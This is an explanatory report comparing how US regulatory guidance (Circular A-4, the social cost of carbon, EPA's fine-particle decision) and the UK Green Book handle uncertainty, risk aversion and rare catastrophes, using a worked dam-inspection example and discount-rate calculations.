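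Clark argued that officials would rely too heavily on very uncertain dollar figures when comparing them with more concrete costs and benefits. He listed eight uncertainties. One was whether emissions are changing the climate at all, though the scientific consensus is that they are. Another was how warming affects the economy, the gap that Pindyck and Weitzman had criticized. Others, such as future economic growth and the right discount rate, affect any rule with long-term consequences.

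The guidance fits poorly with Circular A-4, which treats uncertainty as a reason for more analysis. The circular's exception for scenarios without assigned probabilities would have let an agency show climate damage at $5, $50 and $200 a tonne. Leaving out the price counts the damage as zero in the total, which none of the economists in the dispute had proposed. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped create the social cost of carbon, told the reporter Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

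The Office of Management and Budget still listed the memorandum in July 2026. Clark set no end date for it, and as of late 2026 agencies have no common figure for climate damage.

### Choosing under deep uncertainty

Legal scholars have proposed several rules for officials who face a possible catastrophe without agreed probabilities. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued that officials should still use expected value, with rough subjective probabilities if they have nothing better. If they cannot settle on a probability, they can divide current spending on prevention by the cost of the disaster to find the probability their spending implies, then judge whether it is believable.

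In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and later work, Cass Sunstein defended a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He limited it to cases where officials cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not cost too much. Without the last condition, maximin could justify ruinous spending to avoid any disaster someone can imagine, as could the dismal theorem if taken literally.

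In a 2022 proposal that he summarised on Legal Planet, Daniel Farber proposed that agencies build scenarios and then consider several ways of judging them. One is robust decision-making. Another, α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, where the weight α reflects how cautious the official wants to be. A third, the safe minimum standard, protects something essential unless the cost is unacceptable.

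These rules can favour different options even when everyone agrees on the costs. For the dam, under the 1 percent model, doing nothing cost $100 million a year, inspections $80 million and sensors $85 million. Under the 0.1 percent model, doing nothing cost $10 million a year, inspections $35 million and sensors $13 million.

| Rule | Preferred option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with equal weights on the two models | Sensors | Lowest average cost, at $49 million |
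| Expected value, with a 10 percent weight on the high-risk model | Do nothing | Lowest average cost, at $19 million |
| Maximin | Inspections | Lowest cost in the worst case, at $80 million |
| Robustness | Sensors | Never more than $5 million worse than the best option |

Under maximin, an official chooses inspections because they save $5 million in the bad case, although they cost $22 million more than sensors in the good one. Expected value counts both cases, but the result depends on their weights. α-maxmin has the same problem because, with only two scenarios, its formula is the same as expected value and an official must still choose the weight. Robustness avoids weights but still depends on the choice of scenarios.

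### The environmental-review test

Before applying any of these rules, an agency has to decide which catastrophes to analyse. Farber borrowed a test for this from the federal regulations on environmental impact statements, which covered unlikely catastrophes if the analysis had credible scientific support, was not pure conjecture and stayed within the "rule of reason". The White House Council on Environmental Quality adopted the test in 1986 to replace a duty to analyse the worst case.

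Under Farber's version, an agency that could not estimate a probability with confidence would say so, explain why the outcome mattered to the rule, summarise the credible evidence, evaluate the effects using generally accepted methods and consult OMB on how to analyse the outcome. It would not need a numerical probability to begin. Laboratory evidence showing how a new kind of seepage could destroy a dam would meet the standard even if engineers did not know how often such seepage happens, but an unsupported guess of 1 percent would not.

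Farber chose this wording partly because agencies and courts had long experience with it. But the executive order that ended the social cost of carbon also directed the council to propose rescinding its regulations, and the council removed them all, effective April 2025. Agencies are still legally required to carry out environmental reviews, but now follow their own procedures. Court decisions on the old test still help show what counts as credible evidence, but no government-wide regulation requires agencies to apply the test.

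## The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and the return to the 2003 text

Circular A-4 went almost twenty years without a revision. In April 2023 OMB published a draft replacement, collected comments from the public and nine outside reviewers, and issued the final text on November 9. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) is 93 pages long, about twice the length of the 2003 version, and gave agencies some advice on catastrophes, which the 2003 section on uncertainty lacked. President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025.

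### Changes in the treatment of uncertainty

| Subject | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules above $1 billion a year | Agencies must carry out a formal probability analysis | Agencies should do so "when feasible and appropriate" |
| Very uncertain effects | No warning against omitting them | Agencies should not omit an effect simply because its estimate is highly uncertain |
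| Scenarios without probabilities | Allowed if scientific uncertainty is too large | Same |
| Attitude to risk | Risk neutrality, unless the agency gives reasons | Risk aversion counts where it matters and the agency can practicably include it |
| Irreversible harm | Mainly a reason to consider waiting | Delay may be especially costly |
| Break-even analysis | For important benefits without numbers | Also for the unknown probability of a catastrophe |

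The new wording for the largest rules removed a conflict in the 2003 text, which requires a formal analysis but also accepts scenarios without probabilities. Under the 2023 text, an agency with no defensible probability distribution could explain that a formal analysis was not feasible. But OMB did not say how an agency should judge feasibility. In 2007, the National Research Council had criticized similar wording as too vague.

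OMB was firmer about including uncertain effects. It reasoned that an estimate based on the available evidence is often "more accurate than assuming uncertain effects do not occur". The two groups of engineers who disagree about the dam would value inspections at $50 million and $5 million a year, but leaving the benefit out treats it as zero, which neither group believes. OMB also told agencies not to cut an analysis short because later effects were harder to estimate.

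It added that agencies should be "particularly careful" when interpreting highly speculative effects, but did not say which effects qualify. It described an effect as uncertain when something is known about its probability or possible size. A disaster that has never happened could be classed as either uncertain or speculative. An official could therefore include it by citing the instruction against omitting uncertain effects, or leave it out by calling it speculative.

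For a catastrophe with a known cost and an unknown probability, OMB suggested calculating how far a rule would have to lower that probability to break even. It also showed how to handle two unknowns at once, by listing the combinations that break even. For the dam inspections, the combinations include:

| Yearly chance of failure without inspections | Share of failures that inspections must prevent |
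|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.6 percent | 50 percent |
| 1.2 percent | 25 percent |
| 3 percent | 10 percent |

Engineers who disagree about both numbers can each check whether their own pair passes. OMB cited Farber's criticism of break-even analysis elsewhere in the same discussion, and warned agencies not to imply that they were certain of the answer when they were not.

In a footnote on rules that might prevent a catastrophe, the 2023 revision said it may be appropriate to count the long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the harm to the people first affected. The revision also gave such effects more weight by lowering the default discount rate to 2 percent. At that rate, a loss of $1 billion in 30 years is valued at $552 million today, compared with $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent, the two rates in the 2003 text.

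### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

OMB's most technical change concerned risk aversion. OMB told agencies to find out how the affected people feel about risk when their attitudes could change the result. It also stated that a rule whose benefits come when people are worst off is worth more than a rule with the same average benefit that comes in good times.

Agencies could still assume risk neutrality if the effects on each person were small or if people could insure themselves fully. A $10 billion flood loss shared among all Americans would cost each about $30, so risk aversion would hardly matter. If the same loss fell on 50,000 uninsured households, it would cost each household $200,000.

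OMB suggested valuing risk aversion with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that people would value as highly as an uncertain one. An agency could estimate it from what people pay for insurance or from surveys. OMB cautioned that people often misjudge small changes in the probability of very costly events, and that it is hard to learn what they would pay to avoid an unprecedented risk.

The agency could instead calculate the certainty equivalent from a formula. Suppose that a person has a probability p of keeping only a share a of their income, and otherwise keeps all of it. Their certainty-equivalent income, as a share of normal income, is:

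(p × a^(1 − η) + 1 − p)^(1 ÷ (1 − η))

Here η is the measure of risk aversion that also appears in Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe. OMB's default value was 1.4. For a 1 percent chance of losing half of one's income, the formula gives:

(0.01 × 0.5^(−0.4) + 0.99)^(−2.5) = 0.9921

The person would accept a sure loss of 0.79 percent of income to avoid the gamble, which is about 1.6 times the expected loss of 0.5 percent. Someone who earns $60,000 a year would give up about $477 to avoid a gamble with an expected loss of $300.

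OMB had chosen 1.4 mainly for a different purpose, which was to give more weight to benefits for poorer people. It acknowledged that estimates of risk aversion vary and that other values might suit other rules. For moderate losses the choice makes little difference, but for extreme ones it matters enormously. The table shows the sure loss that a person would accept to avoid a 1 percent chance of each outcome:

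| Income left after the disaster | Expected loss | Sure loss if η is 1 | Sure loss if η is 1.4 | Sure loss if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.5 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.0 percent |
| One tenth | 0.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 3.7 percent | 8.3 percent |
| One hundredth | 0.99 percent | 4.5 percent | 12 percent | 50 percent |
| One thousandth | 0.999 percent | 6.7 percent | 29 percent | 91 percent |
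| Nothing | 1 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

### What the formula implies for extinction

As the remaining income approaches zero, the sure loss approaches all of a person's income, however small the probability. With η at 1.4, the term a^(−0.4) grows without limit as a shrinks, so it eventually outweighs any fixed probability. If applied literally to human extinction, the formula implies that society should give up everything to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Weitzman's dismal theorem also results from this kind of unbounded growth.

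For small probabilities, though, the result depends on incomes too low to live on. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, a person would give up half their income to avoid it only if the disaster would leave them with about a billionth of a dollar a year. If people are assumed to always keep at least 1 percent of their income, they would give up about 13 times the expected loss to avoid the worst case. The answer therefore depends largely on the assumed minimum, and OMB did not suggest one. The result also depends on η being at least 1. If η were 0.5, people would give up only about 2 percent of their income to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

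The formula also fails to rank policies that reduce the chance of extinction without eliminating it. If a rule cuts the chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, certainty-equivalent income is zero before and after, so the rule appears to be worth nothing. With a minimum income of one thousandth of normal, the same rule raises certainty-equivalent income from 71 to 84 percent of normal, which is a very large benefit.

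Income is an odd measure of a disaster that kills everyone. Agencies normally value deaths using the value of a statistical life, which was typically $10 million to $12 million in 2022. OMB restricted this value to small changes in each person's risk, and removing a small chance of extinction is such a change. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 340 million Americans die would prevent 340 expected deaths a year, worth about $3.7 billion at $11 million each. This calculation avoids the infinite result, but it counts only people alive today and assumes that 340 million simultaneous deaths are no worse than the same number of separate ones. In the footnote on future generations, OMB invited agencies to go further but did not specify a value to use.

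### The peer reviewers

The nine reviewers were mostly economists, and their reports appear in Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues (2023), *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4*. Blomquist, one of the nine, later compared the reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2024) and found that the reviewers supported sensitivity analysis but regarded risk neutrality as the norm, with risk aversion as an additional test where appropriate.

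William Pizer called certainty equivalents "conceptually correct" but thought that risk neutrality would remain reasonable for most analyses. Kenneth Gillingham wanted agencies to consult OIRA before using certainty equivalents and to keep them out of the main estimate in most cases. Christina Romer thought they were too hard to calculate and feared that agencies using them would substantially understate the importance of risk. She preferred a standard risk-adjusted discount rate that agencies could raise or lower depending on the rule. Scott Farrow objected that the draft did not justify the figure of 1.4.

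*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) reproduces another review of the draft, by Joseph Cordes. He thought the draft sometimes confused how sure an agency is of its estimates with how the people affected by a rule respond to risk. He wanted agencies to run at least a simple sensitivity analysis and encouraged them to use Monte Carlo software.

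None of the comments on uncertainty that Blomquist quotes is about catastrophes. The reviewers were considering ordinary rules, and their advice is sensible for those but less convincing for disasters that could destroy most of what people have.

### A comment on existential risk

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, welcomed the draft's footnote on catastrophes but wanted OMB to strengthen it (Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier, 2023, *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*). The draft told agencies to cover all "important" effects "likely" to result from a rule. An official could read "likely" as excluding any improbable disaster, so the institute asked OMB to state that the words covered catastrophic and existential threats of very low probability. It also proposed a minimum time horizon for every analysis. Its comment drew partly on work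 by the Legal Priorities Project about legal protection for future generations.

They also proposed treating any rule that might raise or lower such a risk as significant enough for a full analysis, whatever the rule's estimated cost. An agency would then not have needed to know a disaster's probability to decide whether it had to estimate that probability.

Winter and colleagues also thought the draft said too little about conflicting models and irreversible harm. One of their examples was releasing an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which may be impossible to undo and may lead to misuse. They suggested a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. Many economists would resist this because, without discounting, small effects that continue indefinitely can outweigh any present cost.

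### OMB's response

OMB published *Explanation and Response to Public Input* alongside the final circular, answering the public and the reviewers together by topic. The circular shows which suggestions OMB accepted. OMB kept the footnote on catastrophes, with its wording "may be appropriate", and did not add a minimum time horizon. It still referred to effects "likely to result" without saying that this included improbable disasters, and it told agencies to discount all future effects. Its advice on conflicting models remained mostly in a footnote.

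OMB also kept certainty equivalents and risk aversion. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi complained that the only significant change after the review was an increase in the discount rate from 1.7 to 2 percent. Blomquist thought OMB had gone against a near consensus of its reviewers on the discount rate, extra weight for poorer people, and counting effects abroad.

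### The return to the 2003 text

Executive Order 14192 required OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and all its accompanying documents and to reinstate the 2003 version. Like Clinton's 1993 order, it creates no right enforceable in court, according to the text in the Federal Register. OMB carried out the instruction on February 12, 2025, in memorandum M-25-15. By then, the 2023 text had applied to proposed rules for less than a year and to the remaining final rules for about six weeks, so agencies had little time to try its methods.

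In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94, a companion circular on federal programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB listed no further change to Circular A-4 as of July 2026, and none has been reported since, so the 2003 text remains in force in December 2026.

The return to the 2003 text removed the official formula and the value of 1.4, but it did not prohibit their use. An agency could still repeat most of the calculations above, but it would have to persuade OIRA without being able to cite an OMB instruction. For the largest rules, it would also have to meet the stricter requirement for a formal probability analysis.

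Ideas from the 2023 revision may return under another president. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, expect some of the Biden administration's changes to reappear, perhaps in modified form. Both worked at OIRA when it issued the 2003 circular, and they acknowledge that this may bias them.

### EPA's decision on fine particles

On January 12, 2026, EPA released a final rule on pollution from gas-burning turbines and its impact analysis. The agency announced it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Fine particles had accounted for most of the monetized benefits in many of EPA's earlier analyses.

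EPA wrote that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). It argued that the effects had become more uncertain as total emissions fell. The agency would continue to estimate emissions and resume using dollar values once it had enough confidence in its models, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

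Some business groups had long wanted a change. Jeff Holmstead, a former head of EPA's air office, told The New York Times that these groups thought the government gave particles too much weight when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. His law firm, Bracewell (2026), republished the account.

Environmental groups and health experts objected, as Jacobo (2026) reported in *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*. The Environmental Defense Fund accused EPA of ignoring the lives that cleaner air saves in *Trump EPA Finalizes Weak Rule to Reduce Dangerous Air Pollution* (2026). Critics also argued that the public would lose a way to hold the government accountable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Muting Health Costs in Air Rules Eases Deregulation* (2026). EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin replied that the agency would still consider lives saved when it set limits, but Health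 Policy Watch found no analysis of health benefits in the turbine rule.

EPA had a fair point about precision, because a single dollar figure doesn't show how widely the estimates vary. At $11 million for each death avoided, the fourteen central estimates in its 2006 analysis would run from about $13 billion to $140 billion. But under both versions of Circular A-4, an agency can address this by publishing the range. Leaving out the value counts the benefit as zero in the total, well below the lowest of the fourteen estimates. OMB had made the same choice about carbon dioxide eight months earlier.

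The decision also sets a demanding standard for other risks. Researchers have studied the effects of particles on large populations for decades, and most of the experts EPA interviewed in 2006 were confident that particles cause deaths. If that evidence is too uncertain to support a dollar value, an estimate for a disaster that has never happened is unlikely to meet the same standard.

The courts could still limit this approach. Holmstead told NPR that EPA must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how. Graham and Noe expect judges to examine agencies' reasoning more closely after two Supreme Court decisions in 2024. *Loper Bright* ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Ohio v. EPA* blocked an air pollution plan because EPA had not adequately answered comments. A challenger could argue that it was arbitrary to count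 a rule's costs in dollars while leaving its main health benefit out of the total.

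## Risk, uncertainty and tail risks in the UK Green Book, 2003 to 2026

In Britain, no rule is so large that a department must produce a probability distribution for it. The Green Book offers a choice of methods, from a simple range to a full simulation, and officials pick one that suits the proposal. HM Treasury's advice on that choice has changed since 2003:

| Subject | 2003 | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
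| Expected values | A starting point, if officials can reasonably estimate both likelihood and outcome | The basis for costing risks, using "objectively-based" likelihoods | Optional |
| Monte Carlo analysis | Useful with many uncertain variables and expert advice | An option with several uncertain variables | An example of what costly and risky proposals may need |
| Optimism bias | Explicit adjustment | Explicit adjustment | Explicit adjustment |
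| Rare disasters | Possible extra allowance for very large risks | Entry in a risk register and active management | Officials should consider them "proportionately" |

### Expected values and worst cases in 2003

Boateng (2003), a Treasury minister, announced the new edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* in January 2003 and told Parliament that it would encourage a more thorough and long-term approach to appraisal, the British term for analysing a proposal before approving it. One example in the book is a policy that might produce benefits of £10 million, £20 million, £30 million or £40 million, with probabilities of 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent. The expected benefit is £23 million and the expected cost is £15 million, so the expected net gain is £8 million. HM Treasury pointed out that there was still a 20 percent chance of no net benefit, and suggested asking whether other policies had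 more certain results.

The 2003 Green Book also recommended considering maximin, which compares options by their worst outcomes. In its example, one service has an expected value of £1.2 million and is worth £1 million if demand is low. Another has an expected value of £1.25 million but is worth only £100,000 if demand is low. Maximin favours the first service because its worst outcome is £900,000 better, even though its expected value is £50,000 lower. The first Circular A-4, issued later the same year, told US agencies to assume risk neutrality in general, which would favour the second.

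In an annex, HM Treasury told officials that they might need to add a sum for risk aversion if a risk was large compared with the income of the people who bore it. This included "very large risks borne by the whole population". The suggested formula used the variance of the outcome, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. In the usual version, for people with logarithmic utility, the extra sum is half the variance divided by income. This approximation fails for the disasters where risk aversion matters most. For a 1 percent chance of losing half of one's income, it implies that a person would pay about 0.6 percent of income to avoid the risk, close to the exact answer of 0.7 percent. For a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent of one's income, it gives 1.5 percent, when the exact answer is 4.5 percent.

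### Objective probabilities and risk registers, 2018 to 2022

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2018) required officials to cost each risk by multiplying its estimated cost by its likelihood, using "objectively-based estimates" of that likelihood. The 2022 edition uses almost the same wording. A frequency from flood records clearly meets this standard, but it is unclear from the passage whether the considered judgment of seven engineers would.

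Rare disasters went into a risk register, a list that the people running a project keep up to date. HM Treasury wanted policy makers to take such risks seriously and a named senior official to manage them. An entry can alert a minister to the risk, but it does not change the total of costs and benefits.

Most of this advice concerned risks to the government's own project, such as a contractor's failure or a late delivery. For a rule on dam inspections, the risk of a dam failure is part of what would happen without the rule. An official who looks only for risks to the inspection scheme could compile a long risk register without estimating the chance that the dam fails.

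### The 2026 text

The current edition no longer requires objective likelihoods. The UK government accepts that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective", and presents objective evidence as one way to inform the estimates. Departments can therefore use subjective probabilities more easily than before, but they can also avoid probabilities altogether.

The simplest approach is to report the most likely value as a central estimate, with a range from the lowest to the highest value that the effect might reasonably take. For the dam, a department could report a central estimate of zero and a range up to $10 billion. It may "sometimes" use the expected value of $100 million instead. Both figures comply with the guidance, but the department can use only the expected value to judge whether the inspections are worth $30 million a year.

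Other passages lean towards expected values. Officials should include possible future liabilities, such as the cost of cancelling a contract, in the expected cost of risk. The template for summarising an appraisal also has spaces for "expected values and key uncertainties", but it does not replace the separate impact assessment form for regulations.

The government defines tail risks as rare outcomes with extreme and disproportionate costs, and gives a potential pandemic as an example. It warns that confidence intervals and P90 values (values that 90 percent of comparable cases do not exceed) often miss them. The 2003 text of Circular A-4 has no such warning. However, the Green Book only tells officials to consider tail risks "proportionately". It gives no probability below which they may ignore a disaster and no method for including one.

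The Green Book gives Monte Carlo analysis as an example of the advanced techniques that proposals with high costs and high risks may require. Officials can also use decision trees, scenarios or real options analysis. The government warns that real options analysis can introduce "spurious accuracy" because it usually needs probabilities for the scenarios.

The government says it is "not possible to assign probabilities" to climate change scenarios, so officials must assess any proposal that runs to 2040 or beyond under at least two of them, with 2°C and 4°C of warming. If a policy passes at 4°C and fails at 2°C, a British official has to judge it without the kind of average that the US working group on the social cost of carbon calculated.

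The 2026 Green Book also leaves attitudes to risk to judgment. Its chapter on choosing an option advises decision-makers to consider their "risk appetite" and notes that a risky option may be poor value to someone who is particularly risk-averse. Two ministers could therefore properly reach opposite decisions from the same figures. The chapter does not mention maximin.

### Switching values and optimism bias

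The firmest quantitative instruction is that officials should at least do a sensitivity analysis of the preferred option and calculate its switching values. A switching value is the value of an input at which an option stops being worthwhile, such as the 0.6 percent yearly chance of failure for the dam inspections.

A switching value is most useful when officials have something to compare it with. In a 2018 example, cleaning up contaminated land cost £10 million and, assuming the land would then be worth £200,000 an acre, produced benefits of £8 million. The switching value was about £251,000 an acre, and officials could check local land prices to see whether that was realistic. For benefits that officials cannot price, the 2026 guidance suggests a similar calculation, in which they work out how large the benefit would have to be and use past evidence to explain whether that is likely. There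 may be no such evidence for a disaster that has never happened.

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, published in June 2026, has chapters on sensitivity analysis, switching values and optimism bias. None of its nine chapters is about expected values, simulation or rare disasters.

Optimism bias is officials' tendency to expect projects to cost less, finish sooner and achieve more than they do. Departments must correct for it using their record on similar proposals, or generic figures if they have none. In the 2018 edition, for example, officials raise the estimated cost of an unusual engineering project by 66 percent, from £50 million to £83 million, and reduce the adjustment as they identify specific risks.

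The same correction lowers the estimated benefits of preventing a disaster. If earlier inspection schemes cost 20 percent more than planned and achieved 20 percent less, the dam inspections would cost $36 million a year and have an expected benefit of $40 million. The switching value would rise from 0.6 to 0.9 percent. The correction is reasonable if officials tend to overrate their own schemes. But they may also underrate the danger, as Farber feared people do after years without an accident, and the Green Book provides no correction for that.

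### Proportionality instead of a billion-dollar trigger

The effort officials put into a proposal should match its scale, cost, complexity and risk. No monetary threshold triggers a probability analysis. The £10 million threshold in the rules for regulations helps determine whether a measure needs a final impact assessment, but it does not determine what the assessment must contain on uncertainty.

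This makes it easy to overlook a cheap precaution against an enormous loss. Officials usually know early on what a rule will cost, but they learn how much risk it removes only by analysing the risk. A measure that costs £12 million a year may seem to deserve only a few lines on uncertainty, even if it is meant to prevent a £1 trillion disaster. Officials would have to do the calculation to discover that the measure would break even by cutting the yearly probability of that disaster by 12 in a million. The American trigger has a similar flaw, but once a rule's effects reach $1 billion, the agency cannot say that a formal analysis would be disproportionate.

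HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026), a progress report published in June, acknowledged that the department had not yet issued the guidance it had promised on how much detail is proportionate. That guidance is for business cases, which support spending proposals, so it may not settle how much detail is proportionate for regulations.

A department can also leave a disaster out of the monetary total. The government considers effects on national security, which it defines to include cyber security and public safety, generally impossible to price. Officials can describe these benefits in words and still recommend a proposal whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits, although the government wants them to examine such proposals rigorously. This avoids counting the benefits as zero, but leaves no clear way to decide how much to spend on prevention.

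### The ten-year horizon

The standard period for appraising a regulation is ten years, compared with 30 for refurbishing a building and 60 for infrastructure. The shorter period makes little difference for the dam inspections, because their costs and benefits both recur every year and cutting off the later years removes some of each.

It matters much more if the cost comes first. Suppose that a regulation makes the owner strengthen the dam at once for $600 million, which halves the chance of failure for decades and so reduces the expected loss by $50 million a year. At the Green Book's standard discount rates, the benefit is worth:

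- $416 million over ten years;
- $920 million over 30 years;
- about $1.27 billion over 60 years.

The regulation fails when appraised over ten years but passes over the longer periods. If the government built the works itself, it could appraise them as infrastructure over 60 years, even though the dam and the danger would be the same.

A short appraisal period is least suited to a slow catastrophe. If a danger will not arise for 15 years but companies must start preparing now, a ten-year appraisal counts ten years of costs and no benefits. The appraisal does count a rare catastrophe with a constant yearly probability, but an official who thinks in terms of the most likely outcome will expect none to occur. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent over ten years and 45 percent over 60.

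Departments have some room to use a longer period than the standard ten years, but they have to make the case for it. The government wants appraisals to cover the whole lifetime of a proposal. For measures with important effects beyond 60 years, such as vaccination programmes and nuclear waste storage, officials should agree a suitable period with HM Treasury.

### Supporting guidance

In 2018 HM Treasury told officials to use the Green Book alongside the Aqua Book, which sets standards for building and checking analytical models. *Understanding and measuring uncertainty*, part of the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit, recommends that government analysts use Monte Carlo analysis if they can quantify all the significant uncertainties and the correlations between them. The input distributions can come from simple estimates as well as data. Analysts are unlikely to be able to quantify all the significant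 uncertainties for a disaster whose causes are disputed.

The most direct advice on disasters is in HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005), which supplemented the 2003 Green Book. It says that cost-benefit analysis is less helpful when probabilities are unknown or effects are highly uncertain. It then recommends that the public and other interested groups help weigh too much protection against too little. It adds that if a danger could be devastating, officials may need to take precautionary action before they know its probability, then review costly or restrictive measures as research progresses.

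The 2005 guidance also describes a test from health and safety law, based on each person's risk of dying. A yearly risk above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is "intolerable", and officials should be extremely reluctant to accept arguments against reducing it. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, officials should reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means making any reduction whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

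Suppose a dam failure would kill one in ten people in the town below. At a 1 percent yearly chance of failure, each resident's risk is one in 1,000 a year, and at 0.1 percent it is one in 10,000. Both groups of engineers would therefore put the risk at or above the limit of one in 10,000 a year, although the inspections fail a cost-benefit test on the lower estimate. If a disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the probability of the disaster, so a yearly probability of one in 10,000 would reach the limit. Officials would still need to estimate that probability, but a rough estimate might be enough. The limit does not take into account how many people would die together.

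The Department for Transport is revising its own guidance. *TAG uncertainty toolkit* (2026) covers judgement-based approaches, scenarios, Monte Carlo analysis and a framework for deciding how much work is proportionate. In *Forthcoming changes* (2026), the department set a minimum spread for scenarios. Growth in traffic or trips must be at least 50 percent higher or lower than in the main forecast. If that forecast is for 20 percent growth, the alternatives must include growth of 10 percent or less, or 30 percent or more. This stops analysts from choosing scenarios that barely differ, a weakness the Green Book does not address. The rule covers ordinary variation in travel, not rare disasters. The department will publish interim advice, including on climate scenarios, until it releases the full guidance.

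### The case for flexibility and its critics

The OECD defends flexible methods on practical grounds. Some of the information needed to apply the economic theory of choice under uncertainty is hard or expensive to obtain, so analysts use simpler tools with less basis in the theory, such as sensitivity analysis. HM Treasury also had to consider who would use its guidance. Local and regional governments had complained that the Green Book was too long and complicated, and the 2025 review found that these governments lacked analysts. The new edition is less than 100 pages, more than 40 percent shorter than the last. A strict rule might not have achieved much anyway, since Robinson found that US agencies often ignore parts of Circular A-4.

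This flexibility allows inconsistency. One department could value protection against a disaster at zero while another valued the same protection at $50 million a year, and both could cite the Green Book. Outside scrutiny may not correct this. The RPC rated the assessment of the premises-security law fit for purpose even though it called the analysis weak.

Actuaries want the government to go further. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) had called for scenario analysis, stress testing and assessments of resilience when a project could transform the economy or society. In *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), members of an IFoA working group also welcomed an idea from an independent review of the discount rate, that of "social insurance" projects. These projects, such as flood defences and preparations for epidemics, are worth most when things go badly. An appraisal based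 on the most likely outcome will undervalue them, and one that assumes risk neutrality may do so too. HM Treasury's 2003 annex dealt with part of this problem by allowing for very large risks.

The Green Book's discount rate includes an allowance for catastrophes, but Freeman and Groom criticize it for combining very different risks. The allowance also reduces the value of future benefits in general, so it cannot show what preventing a particular disaster is worth.

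*Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a post written in a personal capacity on the Government Actuary's Department's blog, names AI, climate change and demographic change as subjects on which officials should consider several possible futures instead of forecasting one. It adds that large reforms change how people and markets behave, which can undermine the forecasts used to justify them. It recommends policies that hold up across a range of futures, much as the Institute of Medicine did in 2013.

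Both the IFoA and the Government Actuary's Department author admit that nobody has yet found a consistent way to apply these methods in routine appraisals. Someone has to choose the scenarios, and a department could omit the worst one as easily as it can now omit a probability. In June 2026 HM Treasury promised a formal response to the discount rate review and further guidance on projects that bring about transformational change.

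## The catastrophe allowance in the UK discount rate

British officials already use a judged figure for catastrophe whenever they value a future benefit. HM Treasury includes it in the discount rate as a term called L, which it set at 1 percent a year. Until October 2026 the standard rate for the first 30 years of an appraisal was 3.5 percent, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the calculation:

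rate = δ + L + (μ × g) = 0.5 + 1.0 + (1.0 × 2.0) = 3.5 percent

Here δ is impatience, the preference for having a benefit sooner. In the last term, g is the growth rate of consumption and μ is the measure of risk aversion called η in the American calculations. This term reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future and so will value an extra pound less.

For effects on health and life, officials leave out the last term, because an extra year of life is worth no less to richer people. The rate is then 1.5 percent, and L makes up two-thirds of it. At that rate, preventing a death 30 years from now counts 0.64 times as much as preventing one today. Without L, it would count 0.86 times as much.

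### Why a chance of losing everything works like a discount rate

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability, L, every year, and that it would end all benefits for good. A benefit of £100 in year t arrives only if no catastrophe happens first, so its expected value is:

£100 × (1 − L)^t

Discounting the same benefit at a rate r gives £100 ÷ (1 + r)^t. The two results are equal if:

r = L ÷ (1 − L)

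If L is 1 percent, r is 1.01 percent. The difference is so small that economists add L, rather than r, to the rest of the rate.

Read literally, an L of 1 percent implies a very dangerous world:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 26 percent | 63 percent |

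The 0.1 percent figure comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern argued that the only good reason to give less weight to the welfare of future generations was that they might never exist. He put the chance of that at 0.1 percent a year, which was also a judgment.

HM Treasury accepted part of this argument. In its February 2026 guidance, it told officials to repeat any appraisal covering more than 50 years with impatience removed from the discount rate. But the Treasury kept L at ten times Stern's figure, so the rate in the repeated appraisal fell only to 3 percent for the first 30 years.

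### What the 1 percent covers

The literal reading overstates the risk of extinction that the Treasury had in mind. The figure dates from the 2003 Green Book, when HM Treasury stopped basing the discount rate on the returns available to private investors. That edition described L as the likelihood of an event that would eliminate or radically change a project's returns. Such events included wars, natural disasters and new technology that makes a project obsolete. Obsolescence could make a railway signalling system worthless, for example, without anyone being hurt.

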